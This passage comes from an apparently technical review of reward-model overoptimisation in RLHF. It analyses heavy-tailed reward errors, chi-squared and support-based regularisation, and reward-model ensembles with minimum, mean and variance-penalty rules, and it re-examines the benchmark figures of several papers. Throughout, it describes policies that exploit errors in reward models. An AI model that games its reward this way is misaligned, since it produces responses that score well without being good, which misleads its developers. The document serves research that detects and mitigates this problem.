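The constant can be infinite when the reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then reach any nominal reward with a KL divergence as close to zero as desired.

For example, suppose the chance of a score above x under the reference policy is 1/x², for every x above 1. The average score is then 2, and one response in a million scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time raises its average score by about 20, with a KL of only 0.08. If it instead produces responses scoring above 100,000 one time in 10,000, it gains the same 20 points with a KL of about 0.001. If these high scores are errors, the nominal reward rises by about 20 points with almost no change in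 the true reward.

Such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the nominal reward and the KL would both grow. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. In Gao and colleagues' curves, the true reward falls instead, so real reward errors probably aren't both light-tailed and independent of true quality. Independence is the assumption more likely to fail, and Kwa and colleagues themselves say that it seems not to hold in practice.

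They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores on 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal, which suggests light tails, but its scores on random token strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that Starling overrates. A policy that wrote the best string 1% of the time would raise its average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL of more than 13 nats. The catastrophic case therefore seems unlikely with these models, and a reward function with an upper limit would rule it out.

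Even with well-behaved errors, a KL penalty does not distinguish good drift from bad. In the bread example, one policy could always write A, while another writes C 34% of the time and otherwise chooses between A and B in their original proportions. Both have a KL of 0.69 from the reference policy, and their nominal rewards are nearly equal (2.00 and 2.01), but their true rewards are 2.00 and 1.00. No value of β makes the KL-penalised objective clearly higher for the better policy.

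### The chi-squared alternative

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that overoptimisation happens because the algorithms use the comparisons badly, not because the comparisons contain too little information. They propose the chi-squared divergence as a better penalty than KL. KL averages the logarithm of π / π_ref over the policy's responses, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself, apart from a constant shift and scale. A response that has become 50 times as likely contributes 3.9 to the KL average and 50 to the chi-squared average.

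Call the average ratio C(π). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

average of |h| under π ≤ √(C(π) · average of h² under π_ref)

Training a reward model on the reference policy's responses can keep the last term small, and C(π) measures how much of that accuracy carries over to the new policy. The two policies have equal KL, but C(π) is 2 for the one that always writes A and 6.1 for the one that often writes C. The inequality limits their errors to 0.60 and 1.05, and the actual errors are 0 and 1.01. A chi-squared penalty would therefore clearly favour the better policy. But it would penalise a rare response just as much if the response deserved its high score, because, like the KL penalty, it depends only on probabilities.

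Huang and colleagues build this penalty into DPO by replacing log(π / π_ref) in the loss with π / π_ref + log(π / π_ref) and clipping large values. They keep the logarithm because chi-squared alone can push probabilities to zero, which breaks DPO's way of recovering the reward from the policy. The mixed penalty sharply limits how far the policy can favour any one response. If R is the range of the rewards, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about e^(R/β) times as likely as under π_ref. Under the mixed penalty, the limit is about 1 + R/β. When R/β is 10, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

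Huang and colleagues' main result is that, with a suitable β, the trained policy's true reward falls short of any given policy's by an amount that shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C is the average ratio for the given policy. Given enough comparisons, the method therefore nearly matches or beats every policy that the data cover well. DPO needs more comparisons as coverage of the worst-covered policy it could have learned gets worse, even when the data cover a good policy well. Huang and colleagues also construct a case in which every β makes DPO either overoptimise or stay too cautious.

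The proof makes strong assumptions: the comparisons come from the reference policy, and the model can represent the best policy under the mixed penalty. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The best β depends on unknown properties of the policies, so Huang and colleagues do not know how to choose it from data. The proof alone does not show how much quality a developer would gain with a dataset of ordinary size.

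### Penalising only unfamiliar responses

Dai and colleagues go further by leaving responses unpenalised when the reward model's training data support them. Their method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), checks this support for each token the policy generates. They add a second output to the reward model that predicts the next token in the training data, and they count a token as unsupported if its predicted probability is zero. During PPO training, the value function gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and treats the others as usual.

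They first checked whether the proxy's accuracy was related to support. They paired responses generated during training with the starting policy's answers to the same prompts, and compared the proxy's preferences with those of a gold model. The proxy's preferences matched the gold model's on 75.9% of pairs when the responses were supported and 58.1% when they were unsupported, where guessing would give 50%. Unsupported responses also became more common as training continued.

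In the main experiment, the gold model had 8 billion parameters and the proxies had 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion. With all three proxies, the gold reward under BSPO rose throughout training and reached a higher level than under plain PPO, PPO with a KL penalty, constrained PPO or two kinds of reward-model ensemble. Dai and colleagues also tried several KL coefficients. The KL-penalised runs began to overoptimise at smaller distances from the starting policy than BSPO reached without overoptimising. This suggests that some of the drift a KL penalty prevents would have improved the policy.

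BSPO provably converges to the best supported policy, but "best" means highest proxy reward. If the reward model overrates long answers that are common in its training data, BSPO does not correct the error. In the bread example, C appears in the comparisons, though rarely, so its tokens could count as supported and keep their inflated value. Dai and colleagues add that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported response, and that human judgements vary more than a gold model's.

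BSPO also needs the reward model's training data, which developers who use someone else's reward model may not have. Ono and colleagues raise this objection to another method. They compared their own method, which doesn't need this data, with BSPO and other baselines in gold-model tests of summarisation and instruction following, and report that theirs had the highest win rate in most settings.

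## What happens when nominal and worst-case reward are weighted explicitly?

Yan and colleagues applied Xu and Mannor's weighted sum to language models in 2024. In their experiments, giving some weight to worst-case reward raised average benchmark accuracy by up to about one percentage point over training on nominal reward alone. But by the end of training, using only worst-case reward worked about as well as the best mixture, so the evidence for including worst-case reward is clearer than the evidence for combining it with nominal reward.

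The objective is λ · N(π) + (1 − λ) · W(π), as before. Xu and Mannor object to using W alone, and Yan and colleagues also worry that doing so depends heavily on an accurate uncertainty set, which is hard to build for a language model. They train one reward model to supply both terms.

### A reward model with five heads

The Bayesian reward model ensemble (BRME) puts five heads, or small output layers, on one shared network initialized from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters. This takes much less compute than running five separate reward models. For each response, every head outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and its reward is drawn at random from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation.

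Yan and colleagues first train an ordinary reward model with one output, using the Bradley-Terry loss. They then train the five heads on targets computed from its predictions. If the first model predicts that A beats B with probability p, the target scores are α(p − 1/2) for A and α(1/2 − p) for B, where α is a fixed scale. For example, with p at 0.73 and an invented α of 10, the targets are 2.3 and −2.3. The loss is the squared distance between the head's sampled rewards and these targets. Each head trains on a different random fifth of the comparisons so that their scores differ, while the shared targets keep those scores on a common scale.

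In the loss as Yan and colleagues write it, the annotators' labels have no direct effect on the second stage. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses changes p to 1 − p and exchanges the two squared terms, so the total stays the same. If the first model ranks a pair wrongly, the head trained on that pair learns the wrong ranking. The heads can differ in how they extend the first model's predictions to new responses, but none of them is trained on independent evidence of what people prefer.

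For each response, the nominal reward comes from the head with the smallest σ, on the reasoning that a small σ indicates confidence. Averaged over the random draws, the loss for one response is:

(μ − target)² + σ²

A larger σ always raises the loss, so training pushes σ down on every example. Yan and colleagues therefore treat a small σ as a sign that a head has learned similar examples well. But σ is a weak measure of confidence, because the loss is lowest at σ = 0 even when the same response has conflicting targets in different pairs. Nothing in the loss keeps σ high for unfamiliar responses either. With the usual likelihood loss for a normal distribution, the best σ would instead equal the typical size of the head's error.

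The nominal head ranked held-out comparisons slightly more accurately than a conventional reward model trained on the same data (75.6% against 74.5%). The gap was widest in mathematics, at 77.1% against 75.3%. The test did not compare the nominal head, which is the one with the smallest σ, to the other four heads, so the gain may come from the new training procedure rather than from how the head was chosen.

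The comparisons came from two public datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. GPT-4 supplied the feedback in UltraFeedback, so it matters how reliable AI labels are. The 64% agreement between AI annotators and experts reported earlier probably understates their reliability. Yan and colleagues measured it on 85 examples, chosen mainly because two groups of human annotators had labelled them inconsistently. Their 70% figure for human annotators comes from a broader set of 209 examples.

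### The lowest score for a response or for a policy

In the equation, W(π) is the policy's average reward under the reward head that gives the lowest average. But PPO needs a score for each response, and Yan and colleagues give no formula for turning W(π) into such scores. Their plots of the minimum and mixed rewards for individual responses suggest that they took the lowest score from any head for each response separately, which is a different objective from W(π).

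Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. One reward function scores them 2 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 2. As in Grand-Clément's example, the policy with the best worst-case reward picks each response half the time, which here gives an expected reward of 1 under either function. But if the minimum is taken separately for each response, both responses score 0, so every policy scores 0 and the reward provides no training signal.

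Taking the lowest score for each response and then averaging never gives a higher result than averaging each reward model's scores and then taking the lowest average, so the minimum per response is always at least as harsh. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) takes the lowest reward for each response and reports that this caution sometimes reduces performance. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead looks for a reward model that fits the comparisons well but gives the whole policy a low score relative to a reference policy.

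The harsher version can also be the safer one. Suppose there are two prompts, each with a good response that both reward functions score at 1 and a bad response whose true reward is 0. On the first prompt, the first function scores the bad response at 4 and the second scores it at 0. On the second prompt, these scores are reversed.

| Policy | Average under function 1 | Average under function 2 | Lowest average | Average of lowest scores |
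|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good response to both prompts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad response to both prompts | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Taking the minimum over the whole policy favours the bad responses, because each reward function's mistake on one prompt offsets its low score on the other, while taking the minimum for each response favours the good ones. If reward models make scattered mistakes on different prompts, the whole-policy minimum in the equation may offer little protection.

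With a minimum per response, the reward that PPO receives can be rewritten as:

nominal − (1 − λ) · (nominal − lowest)

The weight λ determines how much of the gap between the nominal score and the lowest score to subtract from the nominal score. At λ = 0.6, training subtracts 40% of the gap. If all five heads give a response the same score, the gap is zero and nothing is subtracted.

### The experiment and its claimed gains

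Yan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with PPO on prompts from the two public datasets and an internal collection. They ran 800 steps at each of six weights, from λ = 0 to λ = 1 in increments of 0.2, and tested the policies on 16 benchmarks after 200 and 800 steps. The benchmarks include school mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU), science questions (ARC) and judgements about whether one statement follows from another (ANLI).

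The paper describes λ = 1 as standard RLHF with a single nominal reward model, but the reward still comes from the five-head model, and the head that supplies it can change from one response to the next. The sweep therefore isolates the effect of λ but does not directly compare the whole method with a conventional pipeline. In a separate test, policies trained with BRME did better than those trained with a conventional reward model.

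Yan and colleagues report gains over λ = 1 of 0.99% at λ = 0.4 and 1.40% at λ = 0.6 after 200 steps. After 800 steps, the gains are 2.42% and 2.03%. In their introduction, they mention an advantage of about 4% in long training runs, but no setting has an average gain that large in the 800-step results.

The individual scores in the appendix show how the smaller percentages arise. For each of the 15 benchmarks scored by accuracy, the gain over λ = 1 is divided by the starting model's accuracy, and the results are averaged. This calculation reproduces three of the four figures exactly and the fourth to within 0.01, but it gives extra weight to benchmarks on which the starting model was weak. GSM8K, where the model started at 33%, supplies 40% of the total gain at λ = 0.4 and 49% at λ = 0.6.

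### What the benchmark scores support

The first two rows of the next table are plain averages over the same 15 benchmarks. The third row applies the paper's relative measure to every weight. All the figures are calculated from the scores in the appendix.

| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, 200 steps | 62.8 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 63.4 | 63.6 | 63.2 | 62.8 |
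| Average accuracy, 800 steps | 62.8 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 64.1 | 63.9 | 63.7 | 63.0 |
| Relative gain over λ = 1, 800 steps | – | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0% |

After 200 steps, mixing the two rewards looks useful. The policy at λ = 0.6 leads pure worst-case training by about half a point and pure nominal training by about three quarters of a point. After 800 steps, the best mixture leads pure worst-case training by only 0.05 points, a gap the worst-case policy would close with eight more correct answers among GSM8K's 1,000 questions. On the paper's measure, pure worst-case training beats the mixture at λ = 0.6, one of the two settings whose gains the paper highlights.

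The nominal reward may therefore speed up learning early on and add little later. But the run at λ = 1 does not fit this explanation well, since it should then have learned fastest at first. After 200 steps, its average is almost the same as the starting model's, and five of its 16 scores are identical. One of these, on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, matches to three decimal places. Either this run had barely changed the model by then or some of the figures are copying errors. The appendix also gives two different EQ-Bench scores for the same starting model, 61.680 in the 200-step results and 64.901 in the 800-step results.

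All five runs with λ below 1 outperformed the run at λ = 1, so a single lucky robust run cannot explain the result, though an unlucky run at λ = 1 could explain much of it. Performance fell steadily as λ rose from 0.4 to 0.6, 0.8 and 1, which is some evidence against that explanation, but Yan and colleagues report only one run per weight, with no confidence intervals.

Some of the damage they attribute to nominal training is visible in the scores. Between 200 and 800 steps at λ = 1, accuracy fell from 33.2% to 31.5% on GSM8K and from 48.9% to 48.2% on the first round of ANLI. These falls look like overoptimisation on particular tasks, but the average over all 15 benchmarks still rose slightly, so the run as a whole had not clearly passed its peak.

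The GSM8K result also depends on when training stops. After 800 steps, λ = 0.6 leads λ = 1 by 4.9 points. Stopping the nominal run (λ = 1) at 200 steps would reduce the lead to 3.2 points. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of about one third, the standard error of a difference between two independent scores is about 2.1 points. The choice of questions alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 4.9-point lead, but it might explain the 3.2-point lead. This standard error does not include variation between training runs.

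On MMLU, the mixtures with λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.6 lost slightly more accuracy than standard training (λ = 1), although Yan and colleagues write that they reduced the drop. The starting model scored 63.81%, the λ = 1 policy scored 63.59% after 800 steps, and both mixtures scored 63.52%. These differences are too small to matter in practice, but they don't support the claim that robustness helped on a task where the reward model was poor.

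The paper also gives no values for N(π) or W(π) at any λ, so readers cannot tell whether raising λ increased nominal reward and reduced worst-case reward, as the theory predicts. It does not report how far each policy drifted from the starting model either. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward depended on this distance whether or not training used a KL penalty, so the cautious policies may have done better only because they drifted less. Comparing the policies at equal KL would test this.

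The benchmarks have known answers and don't depend on the reward model, which is an important strength. However, most of them test knowledge and reasoning, while the preference data are about helpful, honest and harmless responses. A policy could keep more of its mathematical ability and still write answers that people like less. Yan and colleagues used neither human comparisons of the trained policies' answers nor a gold reward model.

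The good result at λ = 0 also conflicts with a later comparison by Wang and colleagues, in which standard DRO reached a lower gold reward than PPO. However, the two papers used different uncertainty sets and measured different things, so neither directly refutes the other. Taking the minimum over five similar heads may be much less cautious than using the DRO objective. Wang and colleagues still cite *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* as a preprint in 2026, which suggests it had not appeared in a peer-reviewed venue by then.

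### Minimum, average and maximum

Yan and colleagues argue that overrating a response is worse than underrating it, because training on the lowest reward beat training on the highest on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Their count is correct. Training on the highest reward won on three benchmarks (LAMBADA, MMLU and the third round of ANLI), and the two tied on arithmetic.

The 16 benchmarks are not independent, because three are rounds of ANLI, two are parts of ARC, and two score the same TruthfulQA questions in different ways. Counting each dataset once, and giving ANLI to the minimum because it won two of the three rounds, the minimum wins nine, loses two and ties one. If each of the 11 datasets without a tie were a coin flip, the minimum would do at least this well about 3% of the time. But every benchmark tests the same two trained policies, so one lucky training run could account for many of the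 wins. The paper also reports only the winner on each benchmark and a broad accuracy range, without the margins.

Only differences in how much each response's score is reduced have a lasting effect on training, so the experiment also does not quite vary underrating itself. If five heads' scores for a response are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the lowest is on average 1.16s below the distribution's mean and the highest is 1.16s above it. Taking the minimum therefore penalises responses on which the heads disagree, and taking the maximum favours them. The experiment suggests that penalising disagreement is better than rewarding it, which is narrower than the claim that underrating is generally safer.

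Yan and colleagues also compared the heads' scores with the annotated scores in UltraFeedback, after normalising both. A single head overrated and underrated responses about equally often, while the minimum mostly underrated them. This is nearly automatic, because the minimum overrates a response only when all five heads do. If each head had an even chance of overrating a response and their errors were independent, that would happen one time in 32. Shared errors would make it more common.

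Ordinary training usually uses neither the minimum nor the maximum of the heads' rewards, so the average is a more useful comparison. Policies trained on the average did better than those trained on the maximum but worse than those trained on the minimum, and the average-trained policies tended to decline after 800 steps. The mixture at λ = 0.6 beat the average on most of the datasets where PPO had a significant effect. This is better evidence for caution than the comparison with the maximum, although leaving out datasets where PPO had little effect may make the advantage look more general than it is.

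Other rules fall between the average and the minimum without using λ. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives one from the KL-penalised objective, −β · log(average of e^(−r/β)), where the KL coefficient β also controls how cautious the rule is. If a response is equally likely to score 0 or 2, the average is 1 and the minimum is 0, while this rule gives 0.57 at β = 1 and 0.17 at β = 0.25.

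### Why random rewards are a poor test

In the random-reward test described earlier, Yan and colleagues drew each head's score from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and trained for 200 steps. Training on the minimum of these scores did less damage than training on plain random scores, but more than training on a constant reward of zero.

The explanation begins with a proof that a constant reward leaves the policy unchanged, because no response scores above a correct value function's prediction. In practice, the value function is wrong at first, so the policy moves a little until the KL penalty pulls it back. Taking the minimum narrows the range of rewards, which brings training closer to the harmless constant-reward case.

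The minimum of five independent draws has a standard deviation of 0.67, compared with 1 for a single draw, but the average of five draws has a standard deviation of only 0.45. If narrow rewards were the main source of protection, the average should protect the policy better than the minimum. Yan and colleagues found the opposite with real reward models, so the minimum probably helps for a different reason, such as lowering the scores of responses on which the heads disagree.

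A developer could also narrow the spread of rewards without an ensemble by multiplying them all by 0.67. A method that learns less from every reward model is naturally harmed less by a useless one, so a fair test would need rewards that are partly right.

### When all the heads are wrong together

The weighted objective succeeded most clearly in the toy problem with 8 prompts and 8 responses, where ordinary PPO ended far from the best policy. Yan and colleagues trained three more reward models from different random seeds, set λ to 0.4 and recovered the optimal policy. This probably worked because the comparisons fix the score of the best response in every model, while the scores of responses that never appear in a comparison depend on the seed. If one model overrates a response by chance, another will often give it a low score, and taking the minimum score across the models then removes the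 false advantage.

The heads in the language model experiment can differ less because they share a network and learn from the predictions of the same first-stage model. They will probably share that model's biases too. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that robust training cannot fully prevent reward hacking when all the heads make similar mistakes. They expect better reward models and better PPO data to matter most for long training runs.

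As a remedy, Yan and colleagues propose combining reward models built from different language models. The five they measured ranged in accuracy on comparisons from 78.9% for a model built on Llama-3 8B to 95.0% for one built on Baichuan2 177B. The models' average scores range from −1.0 to 6.7, so they rescale each model's scores using that model's mean and standard deviation on a common dataset. They did not train any policy with this combination, because it would have required too much computation.

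More varied reward models would be less likely to all overrate the same bad response, but the variety would also give weaker models more influence over how good responses are scored. If the most accurate model correctly gives a response a high score and the least accurate one wrongly gives it a low score, the minimum will be no higher than that wrong score.

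## How do reward-model ensembles and uncertainty penalties set the balance?

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response separately. Training combines the scores into one number, and the rule for combining them sets how much nominal reward to give up for protection against errors. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the predominant way to measure reward uncertainty in RLHF. The common rules are versions of a single formula, but in experiments the choice of rule has often mattered less than how much the reward models differ from one another.

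### Three rules for combining scores

Suppose k reward models give a response the scores r₁ to r_k. Coste, Anwar and colleagues compare three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*:

Mean: m = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

Minimum: the lowest of the k scores

Variance penalty: m − c · v, where v is the average of (r_i − m)²

The mean does not account for disagreement, so it serves as the nominal reward. The coefficient c plays roughly the same role as λ in the previous section, but in the opposite direction, so a larger c means more caution.

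Take an example with two responses and four reward models:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Penalised, c = 0.05 | Penalised, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suspect | 3, 3, 3, −3 | 1.5 | −3 | 6.75 | 1.16 | −1.88 |

The suspect response scores higher than the alternative when rewards are averaged, but lower when the minimum is used. With a variance penalty, it scores lower if c is above 0.074, because its extra penalty of 6.75c then exceeds its half-point lead in the mean.

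Caution may be wrong here. If exactly one of the four models is correct, and each is equally likely to be, the suspect response has an average true reward of 1.5 and is the better choice. The argument for a penalty is that training favours overrated responses, so after a long search, a response that only one model scores low is more likely to be overrated than the three-to-one split suggests.

When the reward is the lowest score in the ensemble, a single low score is enough to reject a response, and the penalty grows with the number of models. If the models' errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest score is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean with three models, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. Adding models therefore makes training more cautious, even if the new models are no less accurate than the old ones.

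The variance penalty has a different fault: it can lower a response's score when one model rates that response more highly. Suppose one of the four models raises its score for the safe response from 1 to 5 while the other three stay at 1. The mean rises to 2, but the variance rises to 3, so at c = 0.5 the penalised score falls from 1 to 0.5. The right value of c also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all scores by 10 multiplies the mean by 10 and the variance by 100, so c must be 10 times smaller to keep the same balance. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead avoids the scale problem.

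### The zero point can reverse the result

Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so each model in an ensemble can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt. For the mean this is harmless, because a constant added to one model's scores raises the mean of every response equally. The two cautious rules can give opposite answers before and after the change:

| Zero point | Safe | Suspect | Minimum favours | Variance penalty favours |
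|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3, −3 | Safe | Safe, if c is above 0.074 |
| 6 added to the fourth model's scores | 1, 1, 1, 7 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | Suspect | Suspect, at every c |
| Each model's two scores centred on 0 | −1, −1, −1, 2 | 1, 1, 1, −2 | Safe | Suspect, at every c |

In all three rows, the first three models rate the suspect response 2 points higher and the fourth rates it 4 points lower, so each model predicts the same preferences across rows.

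Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that these constants make the minimum and the median meaningless. They add a small term to the reward model's training loss, 0.01 times the square of the sum of the two scores in each comparison, which pulls every pair towards the arrangement in the last row. This gives all the models the same convention, but the choice of convention still affects the result. In the last row the two responses have the same variance, so the uncertainty penalty cancels out and the suspect response wins for any value of c.

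Disagreement about a single response therefore has no fixed meaning until the developer chooses a baseline. The first row in effect uses the safe response as the baseline. That would be sensible if the safe response came from the reference policy, because the variance would then measure disagreement about whether a change is an improvement. Reward models trained on ratings of individual responses don't have this problem, because their labels fix the zero point.

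### One formula for all three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues derive the three rules from one formula in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. For an ensemble, p gives each model's score equal weight. An imagined opponent may replace p with another distribution Q that puts more weight on low scores, but pays a price for doing so. The effective reward is the lowest value the opponent can reach:

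lowest value over Q of E_Q[r] + η · KL(Q ‖ p)

The temperature η sets the price. To find the opponent's best choice, define Q*(r) = p(r) · e^(−r/η) / Z, where Z is the average of e^(−r/η) under p. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = η · log(p/Q*) − η · log Z. Substituting this for r gives:

E_Q[r] + η · KL(Q ‖ p) = η · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − η · log Z

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when Q equals Q*. The lowest value is therefore −η · log Z, so:

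effective reward = −η · log E[e^(−r/η)]

When η is large, e^(−r/η) is close to 1 − r/η + r²/(2η²), and the effective reward is close to m − v/(2η). As η grows further, the variance term vanishes and leaves the mean. When η is small, it helps to take the lowest score outside the logarithm:

effective reward = lowest score − η · log(average of e^(−(r_i − lowest score)/η))

The average in this expression lies between 1/k and 1, so the effective reward exceeds the lowest score by at most η · log k. This gap shrinks to zero as η approaches zero.

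If the reward r is normally distributed with mean m and variance v, the average of e^(−r/η) is e^(−m/η + v/(2η²)). The effective reward is then exactly m − v/(2η), which is the variance penalty with c = 1/(2η).

For the suspect response, the full formula and the normal version give these results:

| η | Opponent's weight on the dissenting model | Effective reward | Normal version |
|---|---|---|---|
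| 10 | 38% | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 53% | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 99% | −1.62 | −1.88 |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | −2.31 | −5.25 |

The safe response has an effective reward of 1 at every η, so the suspect response has the lower effective reward once η falls below about 7.6. At η = 0.5 the normal version gives −5.25, although no model scored the response below −3, because a normal distribution has a tail below −3 and a powerful opponent shifts probability there. The full formula never gives less than the lowest score, and its value never falls when a model raises its score. If one of four models raises its score from 1 to 5 while the others stay at 1, the full formula rises from 1 to 1.28 at η = 1, while the equivalent variance penalty lowers the effective reward from 1 to 0.5.

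Hahami and colleagues nonetheless recommend the normal version for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about the shape of a distribution. Even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71% with five models. They also calculate the variance by dividing by k − 1 instead of k, which would raise it in the example from 6.75 to 9 and lower the critical c to 0.056.

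Pessimism about uncertain rewards comes from assuming an opponent. The same paper also derives a formula with the signs reversed, η · log E[e^(r/η)], from a Bayesian view with no opponent. Under that formula, uncertainty raises the effective reward, and the suspect response scores 2.04 at η = 5. The pessimism therefore has to be justified by how reward models fail.

Hahami and colleagues also suggest setting η equal to the KL coefficient β by default, which would make c equal to 1/(2β) and leave one fewer setting to tune. But Coste and colleagues used c = 0.5 in PPO runs with β = 0.01, where the default would give c = 50, a hundred times larger. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that η and β play distinct roles and need not be equal. Their paper is theoretical and includes no policy training, so it provides no evidence that the default works.

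### An experiment with noisy synthetic labels

Coste and colleagues describe their experiment as the first to use ensembles against overoptimisation when fine-tuning language models. They followed Gao and colleagues' design using publicly available models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts.

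Because human annotators often disagree, Coste and colleagues made a second dataset with 25% of the labels flipped. They trained five reward models on each dataset, changing only the random seed, which affects the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. They then optimised against the ensemble, either by best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt or by 3,000 steps of PPO.

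With best-of-n sampling and the 44-million-parameter reward models, the mean, minimum and variance-penalty rules each raised the final gold reward by about 30% over a single reward model when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, of the three, only the mean still led to overoptimisation.

A percentage gain in reward is hard to interpret because it depends on where the reward scale's zero is set. The win rates, also judged by the gold model, are more modest. With noisy labels, best-of-n responses chosen by the variance penalty beat those chosen by a single reward model 61%, 58% and 74% of the time for the three sizes of reward model, from smallest to largest. Responses chosen by the ensemble's mean reward did nearly as well, at 58%, 58% and 72%. Most of the benefit in best-of-n sampling therefore came from averaging rather than from the variance penalty.

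Caution made more difference with PPO, where the variance penalty won 59% of comparisons with the smallest reward models and 63% with the largest, against 51% and 56% for the mean. This may be because optimising the mean moved the policy towards responses on which the reward models disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold while PPO optimised the mean, but by only about 20% under a variance penalty with c = 0.1.

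Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation in PPO but did not stop it. Adding a small penalty (β = 0.01) stopped it without visibly reducing gold reward. With a single reward model, stopping it required β = 0.2 and lowered gold reward considerably. This comparison is the experiment's best evidence that ensembles improve the tradeoff. A KL penalty limits all drift, so a developer who can use a weaker one gives up less real improvement.

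The comparison still somewhat favors ensembles because it mostly reports gold reward at the end of a fixed run, when a single-model run may be well past its peak. A single-model run stopped at its peak would have been a harder baseline. Coste and colleagues argue that ensembles remove the need for early stopping, and the ensemble runs did remain stable for 10,000 steps. Some later benchmarks rank ensembles below plain PPO.

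The flipped labels are also an easy kind of error because they were random, so they did not favour long answers or confident prose as human mistakes can. All five models were trained on the same flipped labels, and their disagreement came only from the seeds.

Increasing the ensemble from three reward models to four helped noticeably, while adding a fifth usually made little difference. A developer can't simply train five models and keep the one with the lowest validation loss, because validation loss did not show which single models were safe to optimise. The model with the highest loss did not lead to overoptimisation, while some with lower losses did.

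### Human labels and different pretraining seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and varied the pretraining seed of the reward models, which Coste and colleagues had kept fixed. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model for each task, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant and writing summaries that are factually consistent with a news article.

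The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. On the Reddit task, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they differed much more once optimisation began. When two of these models scored the same 64 summaries, they ranked the same one highest 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26% if they did not.

When a reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points higher than an average summary. Models that differed from it only in fine-tuning seed scored the same summary 1.96 points higher than average, and models with different pretraining seeds scored it 1.68 points higher. Models that share a pretraining seed therefore share part of one another's errors, and their agreement makes the chosen summary look better than it is.

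Eisenstein and colleagues then compared ensembles of five. Their main evaluator was a larger T5 reward model, which counted how often the chosen response beat one from the starting policy. These are the win rates for best-of-n sampling with the largest reward models:

| Rule | Reddit, fine-tuning seeds | Reddit, pretraining seeds | Assistant, fine-tuning seeds | Assistant, pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
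| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

A single reward model reached 85.3% on the Reddit task and 77.9% on the assistant task. In this comparison, the mean was the best rule in every column, so extra caution slightly lowered quality. On the Reddit task, varying the pretraining seeds helped more than changing the rule. Caution was slightly better than the mean only on the Reddit task, with the smallest reward models and, by 0.2 points, with the middle-sized ones that differed in their fine-tuning seeds.

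For PPO, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy at each of several KL coefficients. The next table shows each method's results on the Reddit task at the coefficient that gave it the highest evaluator reward, which makes the comparison with the single reward model fairer than a fixed coefficient would. The ensembles use the mean of their members' rewards.

| Size of reward models | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds | Pretraining seeds |
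|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.34 |
| 770 million | 1.51 | 1.66 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

With the two larger model sizes, ensembles reached higher quality than a single model did at any β tested. This is stronger evidence for ensembles than a slower decline would be, because a developer cannot get the same result from a single model by choosing a better β. With the smallest models, the gain nearly disappeared once each method used its best β. Ensembles also did not prevent overoptimisation at this size. For the ensemble with different pretraining seeds, lowering β from 0.03 to 0.01 reduced the evaluator reward from −0.34 to −0.82.

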